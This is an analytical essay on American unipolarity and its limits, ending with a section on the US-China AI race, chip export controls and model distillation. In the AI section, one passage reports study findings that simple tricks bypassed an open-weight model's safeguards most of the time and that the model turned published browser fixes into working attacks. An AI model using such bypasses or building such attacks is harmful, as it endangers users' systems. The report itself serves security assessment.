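By 2023, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth were calling the world "partially" unipolar, in contrast to the "total" unipolarity of the 1990s. They concede that China has made the waters near its coast dangerous for American forces, and that Washington now needs its allies' help to make sanctions work.

### Beckley's index

The political scientist Michael Beckley argues that total output exaggerates the power of poor countries with large populations, because they use up most of what they produce feeding, policing and caring for their own people. As a rough correction, he multiplies a country's output by its output per head. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China's economy in 1870 was almost twice the size of Britain's, but that the average Briton produced six times as much as the average Chinese person. Britain's score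 on Beckley's index is about three times China's, which is much closer to how the two countries fared against each other.

Output enters the index twice and population once, as a divisor. To compare two countries, one can therefore square the ratio of their outputs and divide by the ratio of their populations. In 2025 China's output at purchasing power parity was 1.34 times America's, and its population was 4.1 times as large:

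1.34² / 4.1 ≈ 0.44.

China had a third more output than the United States but only 44 percent of its score on the index. At market exchange rates, where China's output was 0.64 times America's, the same sum gives

0.64² / 4.1 ≈ 0.10.

The table applies the index to the output figures given earlier for both countries. Each entry is China's level as a percentage of the US level.

| Year | Output, market rates | Index, market rates | Output, purchasing power | Index, purchasing power |
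|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 6 | 0.1 | 21 | 1 |
| 2011 | 49 | 6 | 90 | 19 |
| 2021 | 77 | 14 | 124 | 36 |
| 2025 | 64 | 10 | 134 | 44 |

An analyst using correct figures can therefore put China's economic power in 2025 anywhere from a tenth of America's to a third above it. According to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of Beckley's 2018 book *Unrivaled*, he concluded that American economic dominance was much larger than people assumed and that the trends mostly favoured the United States. He has a reasonable case on the size of the lead, but on his own index the trend favours the United States only at market rates and only since 2021, when the dollar was strong and American prices were rising fast.

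The index also has the odd property that China's score would rise if the country lost everyone who produces less than half the national average, along with their output. Poor farmers may add little to China's military strength, but they seem unlikely to reduce it.

Lind objects that the average hides the part of China that competes with the United States. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people are poor, but hundreds of millions of others live about as well as people in developed countries, and this second group builds the satellites and missiles. Soviet output per head never exceeded 37 percent of the American level, but the Soviet Union had world-class physicists and rockets because its leaders kept consumers poor to pay for them.

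### Two great powers

Lind also uses Beckley's index, but she compares China's score with those of past great powers, not only with that of the United States. She began with lists of the great powers between 1820 and 1990 and the leading state in each period, on which historians and political scientists largely agree. Britain led in the nineteenth century and the United States in the twentieth. For each decade with data, she calculated the other powers' output, military spending and other measures as percentages of the leader's. She treats the middle half of these percentages as the normal range for a great power, and the bottom of that range as the threshold.

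She also checked whether each measure distinguished great powers from other countries. Output per head did not, since many small countries are rich and Japan was fairly poor when it went to war in the 1930s. The other four measures did much better. The table gives her results as percentages of the leading state's level, with output at purchasing power parity.

| Measure | Normal range, 1820–1990 | Median | China, 2023 |
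|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 17–45 | 27 | 130 |
| Output times output per head | 8–28 | 15 | 36 |
| Military spending | 23–105 | 48 | 32 |
| Military personnel | 88–267 | 175 | 153 |

Only China and the United States pass all four tests. Lind goes further and calls China a superpower, because it is also far ahead of the third-ranked country. In 2024 China spent about twice as much on its military as Russia. The Soviet Union, with less than half of America's output, spent 12 to 14 percent of that output on defence to compete with the United States. China spends about 2 percent or less, so it could spend much more if it chose to.

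India has the output and the soldiers but scores only 6 percent on Beckley's index, and its military spending is less than a tenth of America's. Lind thinks it the likeliest country to become a third great power. China's score was 2 percent in 1990 and crossed the 8 percent threshold twelve years later. Germany and Japan are rich enough but have small armed forces. In 2024 Lind expected their military spending to rise only modestly. That forecast may prove too low for Germany, which changed its constitution in 2025 to borrow for defence. But if Germany spent 3.5 percent of its output, the core target NATO members have set for 2035, its military spending would still be only about 18 percent of the American level of 2024.

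Lind's method is weakest on Russia, which spent 15 percent as much as the United States in 2024. Her threshold is the bottom of the middle half of her historical cases, so a quarter of them fall below it, though all were recognised great powers. Missing the threshold on one measure is thus weak evidence that a country is not a great power. Market exchange rates also understate what Russia's money buys at home. Russia's failure to defeat Ukraine, which Lind also cites, is weak evidence too, since the United States failed to defeat the Taliban. Her measures also leave out nuclear weapons, in which Russia is America's equal.

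The case for China is much stronger because it does not depend on the exact threshold. Lind's *The Multipolar Mirage*, published in late 2025, calls America and China "the World's Only Great Powers" in its subtitle.

Lind agrees with Brooks and Wohlforth on most of the facts. All three think China is far stronger than any other challenger but weaker than the United States across the oceans. Brooks and Wohlforth ask when China could take over the American role in the world, and they are right that this is decades away. Lind's question of whether China can already give the United States a dangerous fight is more urgent for a country trying to stay supreme, and she is right that it can.

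### The case for multipolarity

In *The Long Unipolar Moment*, a debate in *Foreign Affairs*, Shifrinson (2023) argued that Brooks and Wohlforth defined a pole too strictly. Austria-Hungary in 1914 was technologically backward and far weaker than the strongest state of its day, yet historians count it as a great power. He argued that a pole needs only "good enough" technology, and enough strength to affect other leading states' decisions in peace and to make a good showing against them in war. He also argued that American officials were not behaving as if the world were still unipolar. They worried that they could no longer meet their commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at once, and they were courting India and Japan as partners against China, which he thought they would not need to do in a unipolar world. He left open whether the world now had two poles or more.

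Brooks and Wohlforth replied that almost any country could pass this test. Their examples were Ukraine, which has influenced the great powers' decisions and made a good showing in war; Iran and North Korea, which have met the standard since the 1990s; and Britain and France, which met it early in the Cold War, a period nearly everyone calls bipolar. The reply is fair to Shifrinson's wording but not to his main point, that great powers have seldom been equals. Lind's thresholds, published a year later, provide the numerical cutoff he lacked, and Ukraine, unlike China, falls far below them.

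In the same reply they accepted Shifrinson's account of the constraints on the United States and agreed that these were tougher than in the 1990s. But they wrote that even if everything went wrong, Russia would take about a fifth of Ukraine and China would take Taiwan, and neither gain would transform the conqueror's position in the world. They seem too calm about Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Losing it would also make Japan and South Korea doubt that the United States could protect them.

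Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former State Department official, thought Brooks and Wohlforth had overlooked the European Union. Its output was $17.8 trillion, close to China's $19.4 trillion, and 26 of its members together spent about $214 billion on defence in 2021. They answered that the EU has no government able to commit its members' forces quickly, and that the members disagree about whom to fear. The American-led coalition fell short of being a single agency for much the same reason.

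Bilahari Kausikan, a former head of Singapore's foreign ministry, accepted all of their figures but called them "beside the point". He sees multipolarity in what other governments feel free to do. After the United States left the Pacific trade agreement in 2017, Japan led the remaining members in concluding a version without it. China has since applied to join, and some members are willing to consider it. Even close American allies keep trading with China, which accounted for about 30 percent of the world's manufacturing in 2021. Kausikan thinks countries form different groups for trade and for security, and that no single country runs them all.

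Brooks and Wohlforth objected that by this definition the world has always been multipolar. They are right that Kausikan has changed the meaning of "multipolar", which normally describes resources. But Bostrom defines a singleton by control, and Kausikan's examples are more direct evidence of control than a count of submarines. Those examples show less change since the 1990s than he suggests. Governments refused American requests earlier too, including Japan over its Gulf War payment and Turkey over the invasion of Iraq. But a middle power that refuses now can more easily turn to China for a market, a loan or weapons.

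### Chinese assessments

Chinese leaders have long preferred to call the world multipolar. Xi Jinping spoke of a growing trend toward multipolarity in November 2014. The description is useful to Beijing because it flatters countries such as India and Brazil, and because China can use it without claiming to be a superpower.

Wu, who heads an institute of international studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, asked three questions about American power in September 2026: whether it is still growing, how far it exceeds China's, and how much control it gives the United States over the rest of the world. He sees weaker momentum in its growth, citing ageing infrastructure, too little electricity for new data centres, rising federal debt, and tariffs that discourage trade and investment. He also thinks American soft power, the ability to win others over by attraction, peaked around the turn of the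 century.

Wu expects the United States to gain heavily from its leadership in AI, but he doubts that the gains have yet matched the investment. He reports that some Chinese scholars expect the AI bubble to burst as the internet bubble did in 2000. That comparison should worry Beijing, because American companies went on to dominate the internet in most of the world after the crash.

Wu told Chen and Cai (2026) in a July interview, *Wu Xinbo on why Trump's 'America first' foreign policy may be driving China's rise*, that Trump's second-term policy was a return to realism, with Washington looking for a more suitable place "in a multipolar world". He expected the two governments to aim for "dynamic stability" by managing their disputes. Da Wei of Tsinghua University told Yang (2026), in *As the US dismantles its global hegemony, will China step up?*, that China's growing influence rests on partnerships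 rather than alliances. Brooks and Wohlforth would count this as a weakness. The United States has defence treaties with dozens of countries, while China has one only with North Korea. But partnerships commit China to less than alliances would, since it does not have to fight for its partners.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 may have mattered more to Chinese leaders than any index. NOTUS's *A Confirmation of Beijing's Belief in Its Own Strength* (2026) predicted that the visit's main lasting effect would be to strengthen their belief that China is a geopolitical peer. Xi probably concluded that Chinese strength had forced Washington to soften its stance.

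According to the China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, Chinese commentators also see the American military advantage narrowing and regard America's shipbuilding decline and low missile stocks as the height of irresponsibility. Another article in the journal found that such commentary increased sharply after each of Trump's election victories, mostly in sources that do not speak for the leadership. Changes in Chinese foreign policy did not closely follow it. Beijing concentrated on strengthening China at home for a long competition, and in September 2025 Xi announced a plan to reform global governance.

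## What the cases share, where they differ and which explanation fits

American power after 1991 ran into limits of capability, cost and will. Capability was the limit when no force or money the country could have raised would have achieved its aim. Cost was the limit when it could have acted, but only by accepting losses far greater than success was worth to it, such as the loss of a city. Will was the limit when the losses would have been acceptable but its leaders or voters chose not to act. Most of the seven cases involve more than one of these limits, and the table gives the one that mattered most in each.

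| Case | What the United States wanted | Means it had | What stopped it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rivals | No challenger of equal rank | Military spending, alliances and trade | Clinton dropped even a mild tariff threat against China in 1994 | Will |
| China's growth | Trade that would make China freer and friendlier | Access to the American market | The Communist Party kept power, and China could also trade with Europe and Japan | Capability |
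| The 2008 crisis | A world recovery led from Washington | Dollar swap lines and the G20 | European governments chose austerity in 2010 | Capability |
| Rival nuclear forces | Freedom to coerce Russia and China | Accurate missiles and missile defences | A few surviving warheads could destroy American cities | Cost |
| New nuclear states | No new ones | Sanctions, aid and threats of force | North Korean guns could shell Seoul, and India and Pakistan feared their neighbours more than sanctions | Cost |
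| Iraq and Afghanistan | Stable, friendly governments | Invasion, occupation and aid | Insurgents had havens abroad, and allied leaders had their own aims | Capability |
| Russia's wars | Secure borders for Georgia and Ukraine | Weapons, intelligence and sanctions | Fighting Russia risked nuclear war | Cost |

The United States was very good at destroying armies but much weaker wherever success depended on other people's cooperation, whether Afghan villagers or European governments. Its opponents also usually cared more about the outcome because they lived where the conflict was taking place.

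The cases differ in when the limit appeared. Russia's warheads, the independence of allied governments and the difficulty of ruling hostile foreigners already existed in December 1991, when the American lead was close to its largest. Of the seven, only China's growth made the lead much smaller. The reasons the United States never became a singleton are therefore mostly different from the reasons its lead shrank, so a theory that is right about one can be wrong about the other.

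### The coalition that never formed

Kenneth Waltz, the most influential modern theorist of the balance of power, called unipolarity "the least durable of international configurations" in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000). He reasoned that states have no higher authority to protect them, so each has to look after its own safety. The strongest state may behave well today, but the others cannot know how it will use its power later, so some will arm or form alliances to offset it. He also expected a dominant state to weaken itself by taking on too many tasks abroad.

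Waltz refused to say when the new balance would arrive, because his theory describes the pressures on governments and not how quickly they respond. Layne, who shared the theory, suggested in 1993 that several great powers would have emerged by 2010. By 2006 he conceded that both men's forecasts of a quick end to unipolarity were "obviously" wrong. He argued that second-rank states had reasons to side with Washington as well as to oppose it, that Russia, China, Germany and Japan all had troubles at home, and that it is harder to combine against a state that already dominates than against one that is still rising. He now expected unipolarity to end between 2010 and 2030.

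In 1993 Layne predicted that there would be several great powers by 2010. China qualified as a great power on the last of Lind's four measures, military spending, in about 2013, so by that standard Layne was only about three years early on the return of a second great power. But in 2026 most careful counts still find one or two, not the several he predicted.

Waltz named the European Union (or a German-led coalition), Japan, China and, in the more distant future, Russia as the likely new great powers. He was right about China, which he thought would rise "even without trying very hard", though his estimate that its economy could grow by 7 to 9 percent a year for another decade turned out too low. He wrongly thought Japan was closer to great-power status than China was, and he expected it to build nuclear weapons as memories of the Second World War faded, but it still has none.

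Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the American lead was too large for other states to balance. A coalition needs a member strong enough to protect the others while they arm, and no such state existed. Any country that moved first would have faced American punishment alone. Matching American weapons was also very hard. According to Monteiro, the F-15, an American fighter that first flew in 1972, had won all 107 of its one-on-one fights as of 2014. Wohlforth thought the main danger to unipolarity was that Americans would lose interest in the world.

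Wohlforth was right that no coalition would form against the United States, which was the main point in dispute, but he was too confident about how long the American lead would last. He wrote that if Washington acted wisely, unipolarity might last as long as the Cold War's two-power world, which lasted about 45 years. Counting from 1991, that would be until 2036. Wohlforth's forecast was off by more than two decades if Lind is right that the world now has two great powers, but it may yet hold if Wohlforth and Brooks are right that there is still only one. A more specific claim has already failed. In a passage Monteiro quotes, Wohlforth wrote that for many decades no state was likely to be able to take on the United States in "any of the underlying elements of power", but China's output passed America's at purchasing power parity about fifteen years later.

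In 2002 Brooks and Wohlforth also forecast that the American economy would return to its relative position of 1991 only after a slump like Japan's in the 1990s. By 2008 its share of world output was already lower than in 1991, mostly because of China's growth and a weak dollar. They also dismissed the partnership between Russia and China, whose economic ties they called "anemic and unlikely to grow dramatically". Trade between the two grew from about $12 billion in 2002 to about $245 billion in 2024. Waltz did better on this question, having warned that expanding NATO while lecturing China on how to govern itself would push Russia and China together.

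Even so, China has not fought for Russia, and it built up its military mainly to keep American forces away from its coast. Waltz and Layne were right that a strong state would arm against the United States, but wrong to expect most strong states to do so. China's neighbours have worried more about China than about the United States, as Brooks and Wohlforth expected. In 1990 the newspaper columnist Krauthammer guessed that American predominance would last three or four decades, and his forecast has held up as well as any.

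### Soft balancing

When France, Germany, Russia and China refused to authorise the invasion of Iraq at the United Nations in 2003, some scholars concluded that balancing had begun in another form. *Soft Balancing against the United States* (Pape 2005) defined soft balancing as the use of international institutions, economic pressure and diplomacy to "delay, frustrate, and undermine" American policies without directly challenging American military power. Pape warned that if President Bush continued his aggressive unilateral policies, soft balancing could lay the groundwork for arms buildups and alliances against the United States.

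Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, objected that governments obstruct one another all the time. In the decade after 1962, France left NATO's military command and bought up American gold, and no major European ally would help in Vietnam. Nobody called this balancing, because people could compare it with the behavior of a real rival, the Soviet Union. Brooks and Wohlforth proposed that an act counts as soft balancing only if the government would not have done it to a weaker United States. To establish that, one has to rule out economic interest, worries about the region, disagreement over the policy itself and domestic politics. They checked the four cases that Pape's side cited most: Russian nuclear aid to Iran, Russia's partnerships with China and India, European military cooperation, and the opposition over Iraq. They found no evidence that fear of American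 power had mattered in any of them.

In 2003, however, President Jacques Chirac of France said openly that he wanted a European pole able to balance the United States. Layne treats such efforts as "leash-slipping", in which a state arms to act independently rather than because it fears attack. The European Union had decided in 2000 to create a rapid reaction force of 60,000 troops. President Clinton's defense secretary, William Cohen, warned that an independent European force could make NATO a "relic of the past", but the Europeans never fielded the full force.

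Lieber and Alexander (2005) gave a simpler explanation for the lack of balancing in *Waiting for Balancing*, arguing that American policy threatened only a few governments and terrorist groups, so most countries had nothing to balance against. Later events support this explanation. America's allies did not form an opposing alliance, and France rejoined NATO's military command in 2009. Pape's warning fits China better, but China had begun arming against American carriers in the 1990s, well before the war he was writing about.

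Other countries' refusal to consent to the Iraq War did cost the United States money. Other countries had covered most of the American bill for the Gulf War, which the Security Council had approved, but in 2003 the United States paid for nearly all of its own war. Soft balancing, if that is the right name for it, could make an American war more expensive but not prevent it.

Twenty years later Paul, He and Wivel (2025), in *Soft balancing in the regions*, answered that "soft balancing" covers only concerted efforts to blunt and discredit a threatening policy, not everyday friction. They admit that scholars still disagree about where to draw the line. They also apply the idea to small countries and to efforts against China. This makes it more useful for describing diplomacy but removes the basis for the original claim that soft balancing was an early warning of the end of American dominance.

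In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called on middle powers to resist President Trump's pressure together. Paul's *Restraining Trump’s America* (2026) called this a "textbook case". It is a better example than 2003 because Carney was objecting to how Washington was using its power in general, rather than to a single war. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Will U.S. Allies Succeed in Hedging Against the United States?* (2026) called diversifying away from the United States "easier said than done".

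### Uneven growth and overstretch

Gilpin, whose doubts about complete hegemony Layne accepts, explained the rise and fall of leading states mainly by differences in growth. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), he argued that a leader's technology and methods spread to other countries, which then grow faster than it does. Meanwhile, the leader spends more on defending its position and invests less. Eventually the distribution of power no longer matches the rules the leader made when it was strongest, and a rising state demands new ones. In the past, great wars had usually settled such disputes.

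Gilpin's explanation best accounts for why the American lead shrank, because it identifies the process that brought China up and does not require China to have been afraid of anyone. But he was about twenty years early in thinking, in 1981, that the United States was already in decline, since it gained on almost everyone in the 1990s. Power has also followed wealth more slowly than he implied. China has had the larger economy at purchasing power parity for more than a decade, but Brooks and Wohlforth point out that the American military lead was far larger than the leads that earlier rising powers had to close. There has been no great war either, probably in part because of nuclear weapons.

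Growth explains much less about the other cases in the table. Russia was too dangerous to coerce even when its economy was weakest, and the Taliban outlasted the United States with hardly any economy.

Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) added that leading states take on more commitments than they can pay for. He thought the United States was at risk of this. But the Soviet Union overreached instead, and the American lead kept widening for about fifteen years after his book came out. Kennedy acknowledged this in 2002: "Being the world's single superpower on the cheap is astonishing" (quoted by Brooks and Wohlforth). The United States still spent about the same share of its output on defence in 2024 as in 2002.

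By 2024 the federal government was also paying more in interest than it spent on defence, but most of the borrowing had gone on things other than war, so the interest bill seems to give only weak support to Kennedy's overstretch argument. Overstretch fits better as a shortage of weapons and attention than as a shortage of money. The invasion of Iraq took drones and special forces away from Afghanistan, and the war with Iran in 2026 used up missiles meant for the Pacific. In both cases the United States had more commitments than it had the forces or weapons to meet, though it could have afforded to buy more missiles in advance.

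### Rules and consent

John Ikenberry, who helped define unipolarity as a distribution of resources, thought other states put up with American power because of how the United States used it. In his account, the strongest state accepts rules and joint institutions that limit its freedom, and gives weaker states a say in its decisions. In return they accept its leadership, since they have less reason to fear it and something to lose if the arrangement fails. Layne quotes his description of American hegemony as "reluctant, open, and highly institutionalized". In *Getting Hegemony Right*, published in The National Interest, Ikenberry argued that Washington had to make sure that others kept "a stake in its hegemonic system".

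Ikenberry's account describes Germany and Japan well, though it is less clear that the rules kept them loyal. The United States went to war without the Security Council's authorisation in 1999 and 2003 and stayed out of several major treaties, yet no ally left. Waltz thought that NATO had survived "mainly because the United States wants it to", and that institutions last only while they serve the states that created them. American protection was probably the larger part of the bargain. Ikenberry's account also does not fit China, which joined most of the institutions and gained a great deal from them but still armed against the country that had built them.

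Ikenberry set a condition rather than a date for the end of American leadership, and Trump is now testing that condition. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the administration as betting, often haphazardly, that pressure on allies can deliver the benefits of alliances at lower cost. If Ikenberry is right, the allies should gradually arrange their trade and defence so that they need Washington less. Carney's speech is a sign of that, but after less than two years it is too early to tell, because allies that depend on American weapons cannot replace them quickly, even if they want to.

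### Nuclear safety without equality

In Monteiro's theory, a country whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack is safe without matching the leader's armies, so it can let the leader stay ahead in everything else. The leader is most likely to fight countries that have no such weapons. Monteiro counts the United States at war in thirteen of the first twenty-two years after the Cold War. Those twenty-two years made up less than a tenth of American history but included more than a quarter of the country's time at war.

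The same argument explains both why the United States could not control Russia or China even at its peak and why neither rushed to match it, although the two facts seem to conflict. China kept a tiny nuclear force until the mid-2000s, and Russia let its forces decay. No other theory here explains both facts as easily.

Monteiro's argument explains China's next steps less well. If Beijing had wanted only to survive, a few hundred missiles safe from attack would have been enough. But it also built the world's largest navy by number of ships, because nuclear weapons cannot conquer Taiwan or keep American carriers out of nearby seas. Monteiro gave no date for the end of unipolarity and thought American military predominance could last. Yet when he published that view in 2014, China was already becoming a serious military rival near its own coast.

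Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, also disputed how much of the fighting unipolarity had caused. He noted that the counterinsurgencies in Iraq and Afghanistan accounted for well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990. He thought unipolarity had permitted these wars but had not required them, and that an "Iraq syndrome" might discourage new ones. Washington has not occupied another country since, which partly bears him out, but in 2026 it went to war with Iran from the air and sea.

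Monteiro best explains why American control stopped where it did, and Gilpin best explains why the American lead then shrank. Wohlforth and Ikenberry explain why most rich countries did not help to shrink it.

### What consolidation would have required

To turn its lead into lasting control, the United States would have had to hold back China, disarm Russia and govern countries that resisted. It would have had to start in the early 1990s, when all three would have been easiest.

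In 1991 the American economy was about 16 times the size of China's at market exchange rates. Suppose Washington had wanted it to be still at least four times as large fifty years later. With relative prices unchanged, China's growth could have exceeded America's by no more than

ln (16 / 4) / 50 = 1.39 / 50 ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points a year. With the American economy growing at about 2.5 percent, China would have had to stay near 5 percent, half of what it managed in the next two decades. Tariffs alone would hardly have done this. Europe and Japan would have had to close their markets too and stop selling China machinery, for half a century, in order to keep hundreds of millions of people poorer than they needed to be. It is hard to imagine a democratic government defending that aim in public, or a Chinese government with nuclear weapons accepting it quietly.

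Russia was willing to sell uranium from its warheads and let Americans pay to dismantle missiles, but no Russian leader offered to give up the whole arsenal. Taking it by force would have meant a surprise attack on a country that was asking for American help, and would have killed millions of people. Even a successful attack would not have disarmed Russia permanently, because Russian engineers would still have known how to build a bomb. Stopping them would have required occupying the country. The U.S. Army's counterinsurgency rule called for about three million troops for a population of Russia's size, 148 million. The whole American military had about two million people on active duty in 1991 and was shrinking.

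Iraq and Afghanistan together would have needed about another million troops. The United States could have paid for a larger army, but it had ended conscription in 1973. To bring it back, a president would have had to tell parents that their children were needed to police countries that posed no threat. In 1992 voters replaced George H. W. Bush, who had won the Gulf War, with Bill Clinton, who talked mainly about the economy.

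The allies would have been even harder to persuade. They had accepted American leadership largely because it protected them and left them to govern themselves. Paul (2005), in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, thought a military coalition was unlikely "as long as the United States abstains from empire building". If the United States had disarmed Russia by force, France and Japan would have had strong reasons to build more weapons of their own. An attempt at consolidation might well have produced the hostile coalition that Waltz predicted and that American restraint helped to prevent.

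Consolidation by agreement would have taken far fewer resources. Washington could have offered Russia and China equal places in a world authority with real power over nuclear weapons when both were weak and wanted American goodwill. But such an authority would have had to inspect and limit American weapons too, and the Senate would not even ratify a ban on testing them.

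## The American lead in AI and the plans to make it last

American companies make the world's best AI models, and in 2026 their Chinese rivals were months behind. Some leaders of the American companies want to turn this lead into an advantage that outlasts the one the United States gained in 1991.

### Amodei's "eternal 1991"

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about what AI could do for medicine and poverty, but it also proposes a plan for world politics, which he called an "entente strategy". Tegmark (2024) quotes the plan at length in *The Hopium Wars* to attack it.

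Under Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build more powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority (the stick)". It would also offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, much as President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme had offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition.

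Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand and "Fukuyama's dreams are realized". The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had suggested in 1989 that liberal democracy might be the final form of government. The United States made China a similar offer in the 1990s, using trade as the incentive, and China accepted the trade but still built up its military. The main difference is that Amodei would withhold the most important technology from rivals until they accepted the bargain, whereas the United States and its allies let China buy most of what it needed to grow.

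President Trump's officials have a similar ambition but put less emphasis on the coalition. Their AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted in Lawfare, opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Five months later, the administration's National Security Strategy rejected global domination as a general aim.

### Anthropic's plan for a lead of one to two years

In *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic said it thought that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and that it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". The company wanted the government to stop chip smuggling and the renting of restricted chips abroad, punish Chinese companies that copy American models, and promote exports of American AI.

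The paper describes two versions of 2028. In the better one, every leading AI company is American, and China does not match their 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. The lead grows as it attracts allies, customers and scientists, and it gives Washington leverage over Beijing. In the worse one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains on the United States by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheaper systems abroad.

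Anthropic gives three main reasons for wanting a long lead. Dictators have always needed human enforcers, and AI could replace many of them. If the race is close, companies will feel pressure to skimp on safety tests. And Chinese officials are more likely to agree to safety measures if the United States is far ahead. China's refusal to join nuclear arms talks from a weaker position casts some doubt on the last reason.

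Anthropic would gain from restrictions on its Chinese competitors. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a researcher repeats what she calls an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The industry's interests conflict, though, because the chipmaker Nvidia would like to sell more to China. Anthropic's argument has to be judged on the evidence about how large the lead is and whether anyone can stop it from shrinking.

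### How large the lead is

Most measurements compare the best private models with the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days have passed since a publicly available private model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

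Other tests give larger gaps. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, gives an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. At finding and exploiting software flaws, the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

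The measured lead depends heavily on the test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so three months probably understates the lead.

Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models private, and companies in both countries have models they have not released. Still, the leading Chinese model is close to the best American ones. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model, which appeared in October, scored 55 on another widely used index. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53.

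The gap in computing power is much wider. Kahl (2026) estimates in *The Myth of the AI Race* that American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

The United States has seven times as much computing power as China, but its best models are only months ahead. One reason is probably that a company needs only a fraction of a country's chips to train one excellent model. It needs far more to run that model for hundreds of millions of users, or to try out thousands of new ideas. The other reason is that Chinese companies can benefit from American work in several ways.

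### How knowledge leaks

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A company that is behind sends the leader's model a huge number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. It never sees the original model's parameters, but it avoids much of the expense of working out what good answers look like. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this.

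Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much distillation has helped them. American companies and security agencies stepped up their campaign against it in the late summer of 2026, and no major Chinese model appeared for two months, until Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some observers had taken the gap as proof that Chinese progress depended on copying. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, calls K3.1 Pro the most direct counterexample to that view, and cites Moonshot's statement that the previous model, K3, improved because of the company's own changes to the model's design and training method.

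One model released so soon after the crackdown is not strong evidence, because Moonshot could have collected data beforehand. But She is right that a copy can't easily surpass its original, so distillation alone would not explain why K3.1 Pro outscored most American models.

Open weights spread abilities further, including to criminals. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. By September GLM-5.3 had similar abilities, and anyone could download it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into attacks that would work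 on users who had not yet updated, at about $1,000 per attack.

Researchers also carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, another Chinese technology company. People who have worked at leading companies know which expensive experiments failed, and customs inspections can't detect that knowledge.

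American companies have become more secretive in response. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could "accelerate other AI developers".

### Chip controls since October 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped American companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rule covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Training a large model requires both, because thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange results.

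Nvidia slowed the connections between chips and kept selling China versions with nearly the same processing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of these, called H800s, to train the model that made it famous. In October 2023 the administration banned their sale to China too. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20, which was poor at training models but good at running finished ones.

Trump blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December he announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, which Kahl describes as Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. Officials thought the sales would earn money and keep China dependent on American technology without endangering the lead. By then China had also used its rare earths to make Washington bargain over export restrictions.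 In early 2026, Cohen wrote in *The Complicated Stakes of the AI Race Between the U.S. and China* that both governments had relaxed their controls on chips and rare earths.

Even the strict rules did not fully cut China off from restricted American chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This is legal because American law covers the sale of a chip but not its use from another country.

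Controls on chipmaking equipment have held up better. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines needed to print the finest patterns on a chip, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. China also struggles to make the fast memory that AI chips need. Nvidia argues that controls push China to develop its own chips sooner. Anthropic answers that Beijing was already spending heavily on domestic chips years before 2022, and that Chinese chipmakers are still far behind.

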